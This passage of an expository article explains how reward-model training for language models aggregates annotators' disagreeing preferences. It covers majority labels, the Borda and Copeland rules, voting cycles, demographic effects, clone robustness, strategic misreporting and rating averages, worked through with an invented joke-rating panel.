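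The procedure starts from majority labels, so it treats the larger camp's preferences as the truth and estimates that the six are 95 percent accurate. The other four match this supposed truth on nearly all the shared pairs but almost none of the divided ones, so their estimated accuracy is 35 percent. Because that is below one half, their weight is negative, about −0.6, and the model counts their votes for B over A as evidence for A.

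The model ends up more certain about the pairs that split the panel than about the pairs on which it agreed. The weighted evidence for the larger camp's choice is about 20 on a divided pair but only about 15 on a unanimous one, because the four dissenters' agreement now counts against the response that everyone prefers. Keeping the model's probabilities instead of its best guesses would not help. They would be close to 100 percent for A here, because they measure confidence in a single hidden truth and not the share of people on each side.

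If the procedure started by trusting the four, it could settle on the opposite answer and rate the six as 35 percent accurate. That solution fits the records less well, but only because the four are outnumbered. Munir and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "noisy sensor" fallacy. Practitioners treat annotators as instruments that measure one quantity with varying error, and so mistake pluralism for measurement error. The criticism is fair for the joke, but much weaker for the factual-consistency labels in the previous section, where the source text determines who is right.

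### From majority labels to the Copeland rule

Training a reward model on majority labels turns pairwise winners into scores. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that, with the Bradley–Terry loss, these scores rank responses by the Copeland rule, which orders them by how many pairwise majority contests they win.

Their proof assumes that the data include one majority label for every pair, and that the reward model can give each response any score. Let wᵢ be the number of contests that response i wins. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to every score is zero, which gives one equation per response:

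wᵢ = Σ σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), summed over every other response j

The left side is the number of wins in the data, and the right side is the number that the fitted scores predict. If response i has a higher score than response k, it has a better predicted chance against every third response and a better than even chance against k. Its predicted wins, and therefore its actual wins, must be higher than k's, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins.

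The equations have no finite solution when one response wins every contest, as A does on the joke panel. A has two wins, but each σ on the right-hand side is below 1, so the sum never reaches 2. The loss keeps falling as A's score rises, so in practice developers stop training at some point or penalize large scores. A small penalty on the square of each score makes the solution finite and preserves the Copeland order of A, then B, then C.

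With such a penalty, the gap between A and B is the same as the gap between B and C. The panel split 6 to 4 on the first pair and was unanimous on the second, but the labels don't record this difference. The size of the gaps depends on the strength of the penalty, so how strongly the policy favors A depends on a technical setting, when it could have depended on the vote split.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that developers who collect several judgments per pair train on majority labels, because the Copeland result means that any Condorcet winner then gets the top score. Training on all the individual judgments does not guarantee this. Their case assumes that a majority of any size should prevail, and their guarantee requires a flexible reward model. For linear reward models, they note, Ge and colleagues had already shown that majority labels satisfy fewer of the desirable axioms.

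They also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. If exactly one annotator judges each pair, every recorded vote is unanimous, so ordinary training coincides with the Copeland version and finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, which may not be the population's. Suppose the developer picks one of the ten panelists independently at random to judge each pair of jokes. A beats B with probability 0.6, A beats C with probability 0.6, and B always beats C. A, the full panel's Condorcet winner, wins both its contests only 36 percent of the time, while B does so 40 percent of the time. In the remaining 24 percent, the recorded labels form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A) that the full panel's votes don't contain.

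### When majorities form a cycle

Sometimes the cycle is real, as in Condorcet's paradox, which would arise over the joke if a third camp joined the panel's two and all three were the same size. The third camp would rank C first, A second and B last, because its members would rather the assistant declined but find a watered-down joke worse than the full version. Two-thirds majorities would then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

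Each response wins one contest, so the Copeland rule ranks them equally and the Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores. The reward model then predicts an even split on every pair, although two-thirds of the annotators preferred the same response in each. Training on these scores doesn't change the three responses' relative probabilities from those in the starting model. Maximal lotteries, a randomized rule described under "Methods that keep disagreement", handle such cases more deliberately.

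No other way of assigning scores would match the majorities better. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, scores can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences form no cycle. They also prove that cycles become nearly certain, and conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences.

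The near-certainty depends on strong assumptions. In the simplest version, called impartial culture, each annotator independently draws a complete ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. With at least three annotators, the probability of a cycle somewhere among n responses is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 as n grows. The more general version uses the Luce model, in which every response has a weight and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, so no response can be overwhelmingly better than another.

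The theorems in this work concern growth in the number of responses, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites it as showing that cycles become nearly certain as the annotator pool grows. Adding annotators can make cycles less likely. If the weights in the Luce model all differ, the response with the higher weight is more likely to win each annotator's vote, so the majorities of a large enough panel will follow the order of the weights, without cycles. Under impartial culture with three responses, the chance of a cycle is 5.6 percent for three annotators and levels off at about 9 percent for very large panels. Liu and colleagues also tried random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, and about 6 percent were cyclic.

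Real annotators don't rank responses at random. If their preferences are single-peaked, like those of the original joke panel, cycles can't occur however many responses there are. A cycle among some responses also may not affect which one comes first. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle while a fourth beats each of them with 51 to 53 percent of the vote. But under their random models, such overall winners also become rare as the number of responses grows.

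The reward model partly determines how many responses count as different. Dong and colleagues point out that a model with a coarse internal representation treats some responses as identical, which hides any cycle among them but also ignores real differences. A finer representation exposes the cycles. In experiments on three real preference datasets, including one of joke ratings, they found that total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

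### Whose judgments disappear

Majority voting affects annotators unevenly because some are in the minority more often than others. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) used Cohen's kappa to compare each annotator's labels with the majority labels on the same items, in three datasets covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators scored below 0.3. For sentiment, about a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement.

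Those figures don't show how much of the dissent was sincere. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30 percent of the labels in the emotion dataset are wrong. In the sentiment dataset, annotators averaged 40 labels each, too few to measure one person's agreement precisely. By a rough calculation, even if every annotator had an underlying kappa of 0.42, about a fifth would score below 0.3 by chance.

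Differences between social groups are harder to attribute to individual carelessness. Prabhakaran and colleagues used demographic information for the sentiment dataset to compare average agreement by race, politics and gender.

| Group | Average agreement with majority labels | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.42 | Significantly higher than Black annotators (p = 0.03) |
| Black | 0.37 | |
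| Moderate | 0.42 | No significant difference by politics |
| Conservative | 0.40 | |
| Liberal | 0.38 | |

There was no significant difference between men and women either. The gap between White and Black annotators is small, about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. The degrees of freedom reported for that test imply about 2,390 observations, but the dataset has only 1,481 annotators. If the analysis counted some people more than once, it overstated the evidence for a racial gap. The gap between moderates and liberals is nearly as large as the racial one, so the null result for politics is not strong evidence of equal treatment.

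In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged whether a chatbot's responses in the same 350 conversations were safe. For each demographic group, they fitted a set of simple rules to the group's own majority labels to predict when it would call a response unsafe. One rule might predict an unsafe label when a false claim is presented as fact and the chatbot changes the subject. They then compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the whole panel's majority labels.

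Most groups had rules that picked out responses they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. Training a model on the overall labels would leave out those objections. The distinctive rules of Generation Z, people with college degrees, women and white people explained the smallest share of those groups' disagreement with the majority. Each was the largest group in its category, so its members had the most influence on the overall vote.

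Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that demographic identity causes these differences. Some of the disagreement also came from misunderstanding, since some annotators marked a response unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had answered well. To study disagreement between groups, the researchers used the majority label within each group, which erased disagreement among its members.

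They suggest adding the minority groups' distinctive rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. The added rules can only make a response look less safe, so the combined model would be stricter than the majority's and would no longer be neutral in May's sense. Every group would gain a partial veto, but this would not help a group that found the majority too cautious.

Munir and colleagues claim more broadly that majority voting typically defaults to a Western, White and male perspective. Their review is a thematic synthesis of papers chosen from nearly 31,000 at seven conferences, and it doesn't pool the papers' results to estimate the size of the effect. Their search terms included "positionality" and "epistemic justice" alongside neutral ones such as "label noise", which may have favored papers critical of majority voting. The most concrete figure they cite on this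 point comes from work on "jury learning", where a developer chooses the demographic makeup of a simulated panel. Changing the makeup altered 14 percent of toxicity classifications, which shows that the choice of panel matters but not which group majority voting usually favors. Prabhakaran and colleagues found no difference by gender, and in DICES the women's rules were closer to the majority's. The evidence better fits a simpler account in which majority labels favor whichever group supplied the most annotators.

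## Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

A developer can train the reward model on every individual judgment, so that the joke panel supplies 30 comparisons instead of three majority labels. Pooling the comparisons keeps the vote splits, but it also changes the top-scoring joke from A, the full joke, to B, the gentler one, even though six of the ten annotators prefer A to B. This happens because the Bradley–Terry loss, when given the vote shares, follows a different voting rule, the Borda count.

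### The theorem

Under the rule that Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician, proposed for elections, each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate earns one point for every rival that the voter places below it. For reward learning it is easier to work with an average. The Borda score of a response y is the share of annotators who prefer y to another candidate, averaged over the candidates that y might face:

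Borda(y) = Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z), summed over every candidate z

Here D(z) is the probability that the developer draws z as a candidate, and P(y ≻ z) is the share of annotators who prefer y to z. A response compared with itself counts as a tie, so P(y ≻ y) is one half. If all candidates are equally likely, this average ranks responses in the same order as Borda's points.

The theorem is that the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit pooled comparisons put the responses in order of their Borda scores. It rests on four idealized assumptions:

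- The developer has enough comparisons to know the true vote share on every pair.
- Both responses in a comparison are independent draws from the same distribution D.
- The reward model can give each response any score, regardless of the scores of the others.
- The best-fitting scores are finite. They would not be if, for example, every annotator preferred one response to all the rest.

The proof looks at what happens to the loss when one score moves. Of the comparisons between y and z, a share P(y ≻ z) adds −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) each, and the rest add −log σ(r(z) − r(y)). Raising r(y) slightly therefore changes the average loss on this pair at the rate

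σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)

which is the share the model predicts for y minus the share y actually got. At the minimum, these errors must cancel for each response, once each has been weighted by how often the other candidate appears. That gives

Σ D(z) · P(y ≻ z) = Σ D(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with r(y). So one response has a higher fitted score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The argument for majority labels in the previous section had the same form, but used contests won instead of vote shares. Recording a 6 to 4 vote simply as a win therefore turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule.

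Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. These early authors assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results, so each player had one true strength, which the ranking only had to recover. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated it for reward learning in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Their version applies to what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a judgment but isn't available to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the instructions the annotator was following.

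### What the panel's scores look like

On the panel, B collects 14 Borda points, A collects 12 and C collects 4.

| Response | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Borda points | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full joke) | – | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| B (gentler joke) | 4 | – | 10 | 14 | 0.31 |
| C (refusal) | 4 | 0 | – | 4 | −1.24 |

Only the differences between fitted scores matter, so A's score is set to zero for convenience. The reward model uses these scores to predict how annotators will vote, and the predictions can be checked against the votes used to fit the scores.

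| Pair | Share on the panel | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 58 percent of annotators prefer B to A, but 60 percent actually prefer A to B. More data of the same kind would not help, because no set of scores can reproduce all three shares. B beats C by much more than A does, and a Bradley–Terry model, like a chess rating system, treats a bigger win over a common opponent as evidence of greater strength. That evidence outweighs B's narrow loss to A. All three predictions are off by 18 points because the errors for each response must cancel. A's predicted share, for example, is 18 points too low against B and 18 points too high against C.

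If the developer removes C, only the 6 to 4 vote between A and B remains, and A leads by about 0.41. No annotator ranks C first, and none has changed their mind about A and B. Arrow's theorem leads us to expect this failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives from the Borda count.

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on the preferences of an invented population with the same rankings as the panel, in the same proportions, but of colors instead of jokes. Three people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons, each time drawing two colors and one person at random. They fitted a reward model to this data and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name its favorite color. The trained model answered red, the counterpart of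 B, with a probability close to 1. When the researchers left green out of the data, it almost always answered blue.

The experiment shows that ordinary training with a neural network can follow the theorem closely. The researchers used single-word answers and built the disagreement into the data, so the experiment can't show how often real preferences look like this. The fitted scores imply a split of about 58 to 42 between red and blue, which became near certainty in the policy after the last training step. In another run, the preferences formed a cycle that gave all three colors the same Borda score. The policy still chose green almost every time, which the researchers attribute to randomness in training.

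Siththaranjan and colleagues also used real data, from a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some responses by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 percent of these prompts. The one trained only on harmlessness did so for 3.7 percent, but was no better than chance at judging which of two ordinary answers was more helpful. Training on the pooled data gave 25.1 percent. The pooled model had no information about which standard each judgment used, so it combined the two in a way nobody had specified. Many other ways of mixing the two datasets would also have given an intermediate result, so this is evidence of hidden aggregation in general rather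 than of the Borda count in particular.

### The case for the compromise

The Borda count is working as intended when it picks B, which all ten annotators rank first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe the rule as favoring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, so that it picks the response to which no subgroup strongly objects. This is a sensible aim for an assistant that will give much the same answer to everyone. Here, choosing B over A gives six people their second choice instead of their favorite, but it spares the other four the response they like least.

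The Borda count also uses information that majority labels discard. It gives the panel's unanimous preference for B over C more weight than a 6 to 4 split. The economist Eric Maskin has defended the rule on related grounds. He relaxes Arrow's independence condition so that the collective order of two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them. The Borda count is then the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition, Arrow's other conditions, May's axioms and a mild consistency requirement.

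The standard complaint about the Borda count is that it rewards bland options. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an extreme, artificial example in which the options are numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone values an option below 0.8 at its own number. From 0.8 upward, half the people value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The average value therefore keeps rising up to 1, but the Borda score drops sharply at 0.8. The option at 1 is worth 2 to half the population and nothing to the rest, and its Borda score works out to 0.55. An option that everyone values at 0.46 scores slightly higher. When the researchers fitted an ordinary preference model to comparisons from this population, its scores closely followed the Borda scores rather than the average values.

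Whether that is a fault depends on the subject. A rule that marks down whatever half the annotators dislike works badly for a reader who wants a distinctive short story, but it helps protect against a response that half the users find delightful and the other half find humiliating. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An option can also win the Borda count by being everyone's second choice, even if another option would do more good. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) constructs a small case in which the Borda winner does not have the highest total utility.

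### What else is in the pool

Broad acceptability is always relative to something. B looks good on the panel partly because the refusal was there for it to beat, and how often the refusal appears turns out to decide the winner. Using the panel's vote shares in the formula for the Borda score gives

Borda(A) = 0.5 · D(A) + 0.6 · D(B) + 0.6 · D(C)

Borda(B) = 0.4 · D(A) + 0.5 · D(B) + 1.0 · D(C)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so B's lead over A is 0.5 · D(C) − 0.1. B wins only if refusals make up more than a fifth of the candidates. B won above because all three responses were equally likely, so refusals made up a third.

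In practice, the candidates usually come from an earlier version of the language model. Given the same ten people with the same opinions, the reward model will favor the gentler joke if that version declines to joke about religion a third of the time, and the full joke if it declines a tenth of the time. The earlier version's more frequent refusals therefore lead to a tamer assistant.

Developers can also shift the result by choosing which pairs to send to annotators. If annotators compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C, A comes first. A developer might well do this to save money, since another comparison between a joke and a refusal adds little information when the user asked for a joke. The theorem's second assumption may then no longer hold, and the fitted order may not be a Borda order under any distribution of candidates.

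Near-duplicates distort the pool in a similar way, and language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the candidates are four wordings of the gentler joke (B), one full joke (A) and one refusal, and annotators are indifferent among the four wordings. Refusals are now one candidate in six, which is below the threshold, so A gets the top score. B loses its lead because of the extra wordings, since A beats each of them by 6 to 4 and they only tie with one another.

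Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is vulnerable to this problem and propose a remedy. Their requirement, as Halpern and colleagues set it out, has two parts. When a developer adds a response that is almost identical to an existing one, the two should receive almost the same score, and the scores of the responses already in the pool should barely move. To achieve this, the remedy gives each candidate a weight that reflects how much of the space of possible responses it represents:

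1. Draw a point at random from the space of possible responses.
2. Assign the point to the nearest candidate.
3. Give each candidate a weight equal to its chance of receiving the point.
4. Multiply each comparison's contribution to the loss by the weights of the two responses.

The four wordings of the gentler joke are nearly identical, so they share the weight that a single wording would have had. The refusal's weight stays about the same however many wordings there are. The guarantee requires that small changes to a response produce only small changes in the vote shares. Procaccia and colleagues also compared the two methods using neural networks and found that near-duplicates affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

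The weights depend on how the distance between responses is measured, and this can decide which response wins, just as the sampling did. Suppose the panel's responses lie on a line, with the full joke at 0, the refusal at 1 and the gentler joke somewhere between. The refusal represents every point on the line that is closer to it than to the gentler joke. If the gentler joke is at 0.5, the refusal has a weight of 0.25 and B wins. If it is at 0.7, the refusal has a weight of 0.15 and A wins. The distances come from the developer's numerical representation of text, since nobody asked the annotators how similar the responses are. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy replaces the problem of spotting duplicates with that of specifying when two responses are close.

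### Reversing a unanimous preference

The discussion so far assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Under that assumption, the Borda count respects unanimity. If everyone prefers one response to another, the first also does at least as well against every third response, so its Borda score is higher. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so this guarantee can fail.

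Ge and colleagues prove this with six responses and two numerical features. To illustrate their construction, suppose the responses are jokes, the first feature is how sharp a joke is, and the second is how well written it is. Three of the responses are a sharp joke (2, 1), a medium joke (1, 1) and a mild, clumsy one (0, 0). The other three are revisions of these jokes, each very slightly less sharp than the original. The revision of the mild joke is also very slightly better written.

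Six of ten annotators like sharp jokes but care even more about good writing. The other four care only that a joke be mild. All ten prefer the revised mild joke to the original, the six because it is better written and the four because it is milder. On each of the other 14 pairs, the sharper joke wins 6 to 4.

A linear reward model has to fit all these comparisons with one weight for sharpness and one for writing. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, if the revisions are close enough to the originals, the best fit gives sharpness a weight of about 0.27 and writing a weight near zero, because sharpness alone accounts for the 6 to 4 votes. The revised mild joke is slightly less sharp than the original, so it gets the lower score, even though every annotator preferred it.

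The unanimous vote has little influence because the two jokes barely differ. The model would need very large weights to predict that vote well, and those weights would ruin its predictions on pairs that differ a lot. The same problem could affect small edits that everyone would welcome, if the edit also changes the text slightly in a way that raters disfavor in most other comparisons.

Ge and colleagues show that changing the loss function does not solve this, at least within a wide class of convex losses. Using only the direction of each majority doesn't solve it either, since no linear rule limited to that information can always respect unanimity. Their solution is a rule that chooses among the rankings that a linear model can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the places from the top down, each time taking the response with the best Copeland score that can still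 go there. The rule is feasible to compute, but the developer has to know which preferences are unanimous, and that takes several judgments per pair.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A linear model with fixed features corresponds to a language model whose internal representation is frozen while the developer trains a final scoring layer. Developers often train the representation as well, which gives the model more flexibility to fit the unanimous pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, later work by Hollender and Kraiczy extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model, so flexibility alone does not guarantee that a model will fit such a pair.

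### The reward for misreporting

Under the Borda count, how annotators rank the refusal can affect which of two jokes scores higher, so they have a reason to lie about that ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this weakness, long known in voting theory, carries over to reward learning.

The six annotators on the panel who want the full joke (A) are on the losing side. Suppose three of them claim to like the gentler joke (B) least, reporting A over C over B instead of A over B over C. B loses three points and C gains three. The totals are now 12 for A, 11 for B and 7 for C, so the full joke wins. The false rankings work because they hide how broadly B is liked. Under majority voting, these annotators would have had no reason to misreport, since A already wins both its contests.

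How much the liars gain depends on the last stage of training. In this example, the starting model is equally likely to give each of the three responses, and β is the strength of optimization, as before.

| Response | β = 1, honest | β = 1, three misreport | β = 10, honest | β = 10, three misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (full joke) | 38% | 42% | 5% | 80% |
| B (gentler joke) | 51% | 37% | 95% | 20% |
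| C (refusal) | 11% | 21% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With gentle optimization, the lie makes the full joke slightly more common but nearly doubles the rate of refusals, which the liars like least, so many of them would regret lying. With strong optimization, almost all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, and the liars benefit greatly. Spreading probability over several responses therefore gives some protection against manipulation, but only while the developer doesn't optimize strongly.

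Annotators who wanted to do this would face practical obstacles. They see only a few pairs at a time, they don't know how others have voted, and a paid contractor may not care how an assistant tells jokes. The risk is greater when the feedback comes from an assistant's own users, who may care a great deal and can organize. Some risk is unavoidable. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that voters can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly under any rule that picks a single winner from three or more possible winners, unless one voter alone decides the outcome.

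### Does judging each pair once restore majority rule?

The Borda theorem makes the success of RLHF look puzzling to anyone who thinks an aggregation rule should respect majorities. Xiao and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, answer that developers usually pay for one judgment per pair. Ordinary training then coincides with the Copeland rule, and it recovers the whole majority ranking whenever the recorded labels contain no cycles.

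The mathematics is sound, but the majority for each pair is one person. When a different panelist judges each pair of jokes, as in the previous section's example, the recorded labels usually miss the panel's real Condorcet winner. For InstructGPT, a single annotator ranked all the responses they saw for a prompt, so the recorded Condorcet winner is that annotator's favorite. On the joke panel, that would be the full joke for 60 percent of the possible annotators and the gentler one for the other 40 percent. Collecting more judgments per pair would measure the panel's majority more accurately, but it would also bring back the vote shares, and with them the Borda count, which the defense avoids only because each pair has one judge.

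Under this premise, the scores may not reflect even a unanimous preference. Each pair had only one judge, so every recorded preference was trivially unanimous, but if the labels form a cycle, all three responses get equal scores. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this failure and call the agreement between standard training and majority rule "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of annotation.

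Another difficulty is that a reward model has to generalize. Imagine 1,000 prompts that ask for a joke about a religion. Each comes with a full joke, a gentler joke and a refusal, and a panelist chosen at random for that prompt ranks the three. Every pair has exactly one judge, as the defense requires. A reward model with a separate score for every response to every prompt would put the full joke first on about 600 prompts and the gentler joke first on about 400. It would satisfy the majority axioms on all 1,000 prompts but could not score responses to a new one.

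A useful reward model has to treat the prompts as alike and group the responses into three types. It then in effect fits the votes of all the annotators who judged each type of pair, so the dataset still contains their disagreement even though each individual pair was judged only once. About 60 percent preferred the full joke to the gentler one, about 60 percent preferred the full joke to the refusal, and everyone preferred the gentler joke to the refusal. These shares match the panel's, so the model learns to rank the gentler joke first.

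Halpern and colleagues note that RLHF methods have succeeded on tasks where annotators largely agree, and this agreement may be a simpler explanation for the good results. When nearly everyone ranks the responses in the same order, the Borda count and majority rule both return that order.

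## Averaging ratings and the problem of intensity

On the invented panel, majority voting picks the full joke (A) and pooled comparisons pick the gentler one (B). The rankings can't show which choice would please the ten annotators more overall, because they leave out preference intensity, meaning how much a person prefers one response to another. A developer can ask about intensity by having annotators rate each response, say from 0 to 10. The reward model is then trained to predict the ratings.

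The loss function determines the aggregation rule for ratings, as it does for comparisons. Suppose several annotators rate one response, where xᵢ is annotator i's rating and r is the reward model's score. The squared-error loss, Σ(r − xᵢ)², is lowest where Σ(r − xᵢ) = 0, which makes r the mean rating. The absolute-error loss, Σ|r − xᵢ|, is lowest when r is the median, the middle rating in sorted order.

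More than one set of ratings fits the panel's rankings. In one, the six annotators who prefer the full joke rate it only slightly above the gentler one, while the other four detest the full joke.

| First set | A (full joke) | B (gentler joke) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six annotators | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Four annotators | 0 | 9 | 8 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Median | 6 | 5 | 1 |

In the second, the six love the full joke, and the four only mildly prefer the alternatives.

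| Second set | A (full joke) | B (gentler joke) | C (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six annotators | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Four annotators | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mean | 6.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Median | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The mean picks B from the first set and A from the second. A rule that uses only rankings has to treat the two sets alike. Majority voting picks A both times and the Borda count picks B both times, so each fails to pick the response with the higher mean in one of the two sets.

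### What one annotator's points are worth

In the first set, choosing A over B gains the six annotators one point each, for a total of 6, and loses the other four nine points each, for a total of 36. Comparing these totals assumes that a point means the same for every annotator, so that one person's step from 5 to 6 is as large as another's. This is an interpersonal comparison of utility, where utility is a numerical measure of how good an outcome is for a person. The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation could verify such a comparison, and Arrow left intensity out of his framework for a similar reason.

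A rough comparison is enough, though. In the first set, B has the higher total unless a point from the six annotators is worth more than six times a point from the other four. In the second set, A has the higher total unless a point from the four is worth more than six times a point from the six. A developer who thinks people's scales differ by a factor of two or three can still trust both results.

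If everyone rates every response, averaging only requires that a one-point difference represent the same difference in quality for each annotator. An annotator who adds two points to all their ratings raises every mean equally and changes no ranking. In most datasets, however, annotators rate different responses, so a generous annotator raises the scores of only the responses they rated. Pairwise comparisons avoid this problem because generosity toward both responses cancels out.

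### Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest formal argument for adding up utilities comes from John Harsanyi, a Hungarian-American economist, who published it in 1955. It concerns preferences over lotteries, in which each outcome has a known probability. That suits language models well, since a policy is itself a lottery over responses. The theorem has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so the person values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
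- The group's preferences over lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W(y) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(y) + constant

Here uᵢ(y) is person i's utility for response y, and wᵢ is that person's weight. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify judging AI models by such weighted sums.

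The theorem determines neither the weights nor the scales of the utilities. These premises even permit zero or negative weights, which a stronger unanimity condition would exclude. A person's choices among lotteries fix their utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Multiplying one annotator's utilities by ten and dividing their weight by ten leaves W unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone chooses a common unit, which is itself an interpersonal comparison.

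Ratings are also not automatically utilities in Harsanyi's sense. In the first set, the six rate B four-fifths of the way from C to A. If their ratings are utilities in this sense, each person should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C. In the second set, the matching lottery has only a 20 percent chance of A. A developer could ask annotators about such lotteries, but their answers would not show how one person's unit of utility compares with another's.

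The American economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the premise about the group's preferences. Suppose always telling the full joke and always telling the gentler one have the same value of W. The theorem then implies that tossing a coin for each request is no better than either. Someone who cares about fairness might prefer the coin, because it gives both camps a chance of getting the joke they like.

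### Rescaling each annotator's ratings

Some people use the whole of a ten-point scale and others stay between 4 and 7. A developer can correct for this by rescaling each annotator's ratings so that their lowest becomes 0 and highest 1. In the second set, this turns the four annotators' mild two-point preference into opposition as strong as anyone's. A still wins, but its lead shrinks from 6.8 against 2.8 to 0.60 against 0.52.

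After rescaling, the result depends only on where the six put the gentler joke between the refusal and the full joke. If they put it a fraction t of the way up, A's mean is 0.6 and B's is 0.6t + 0.4, so B wins whenever t is above one third. If the six had rated B at 5 instead of 2 in the second set, A would still have the higher raw mean, 6.8 to 4.6, but B would have the higher rescaled mean, 0.7 to 0.6.

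Rescaling, unlike averaging raw ratings, also makes the outcome depend on which responses are available. Without the refusal, rescaling gives each annotator's favorite joke a 1 and the other a 0, which amounts to a majority vote. In the first set, A then wins by 0.6 to 0.4, although nobody has changed their rating of either joke.

Rescaling over many items makes this less severe. The developer subtracts each annotator's average rating and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely their ratings vary. This assumes that all annotators feel equally strongly, on average, about the items they judged. It removes a habit of giving extreme scores, but it also removes real differences in how much people care, and the developer can't tell the two apart from the ratings alone. Averaging the raw ratings instead assumes that all differences in spread reflect differences in how strongly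 people feel.

### Polarization and exaggeration

In the first set, the full joke averages 3.6 and the refusal 3.8, but each response was rated very low by the people the other one suits. Four people gave the full joke a 0, and six gave the refusal a 1. The means alone make the two responses look similar and mediocre, so the developer would have to store the spread of ratings as well to see this division.

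Some rules directly penalize such division. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Both average 2, but Nash welfare multiplies utilities instead of adding them, so it favors the first response, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

A developer who has only comparisons can't apply this rule without further assumptions, because comparisons carry information about the gaps between a person's utilities but not about where zero lies. Adding 10 to both utilities of everyone in the second half leaves each person's choices unchanged, but the products become 2 × 12 = 24 and 3 × 11 = 33, which reverses the order. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum plus a constant gives the same order for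 every set of utilities that fits the comparisons. This also rules out ranking responses by how they treat the worst-off person. They adopt the plain average as the natural target but acknowledge that this is a policy choice and not a purely technical one.

Averages also reward exaggeration. If the six annotators in the first set reported 10, 0 and 0 instead of 6, 5 and 1, the means would become 6.0, 3.6 and 3.2, and A would win. The other four could not change the medians by exaggerating, because in both sets the median for each response is the rating that the six gave it. The median therefore resists exaggeration by a minority, but for the same reason it does not reflect a minority's sincere distress. Wojtowicz and colleagues face the same trade-off when they design rules that nobody can gain from manipulating. One of their solutions reduces each person's preferences to a yes-or-no vote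 on each decision, which leaves no intensity to exaggerate.

### What one comparison per annotator can't show

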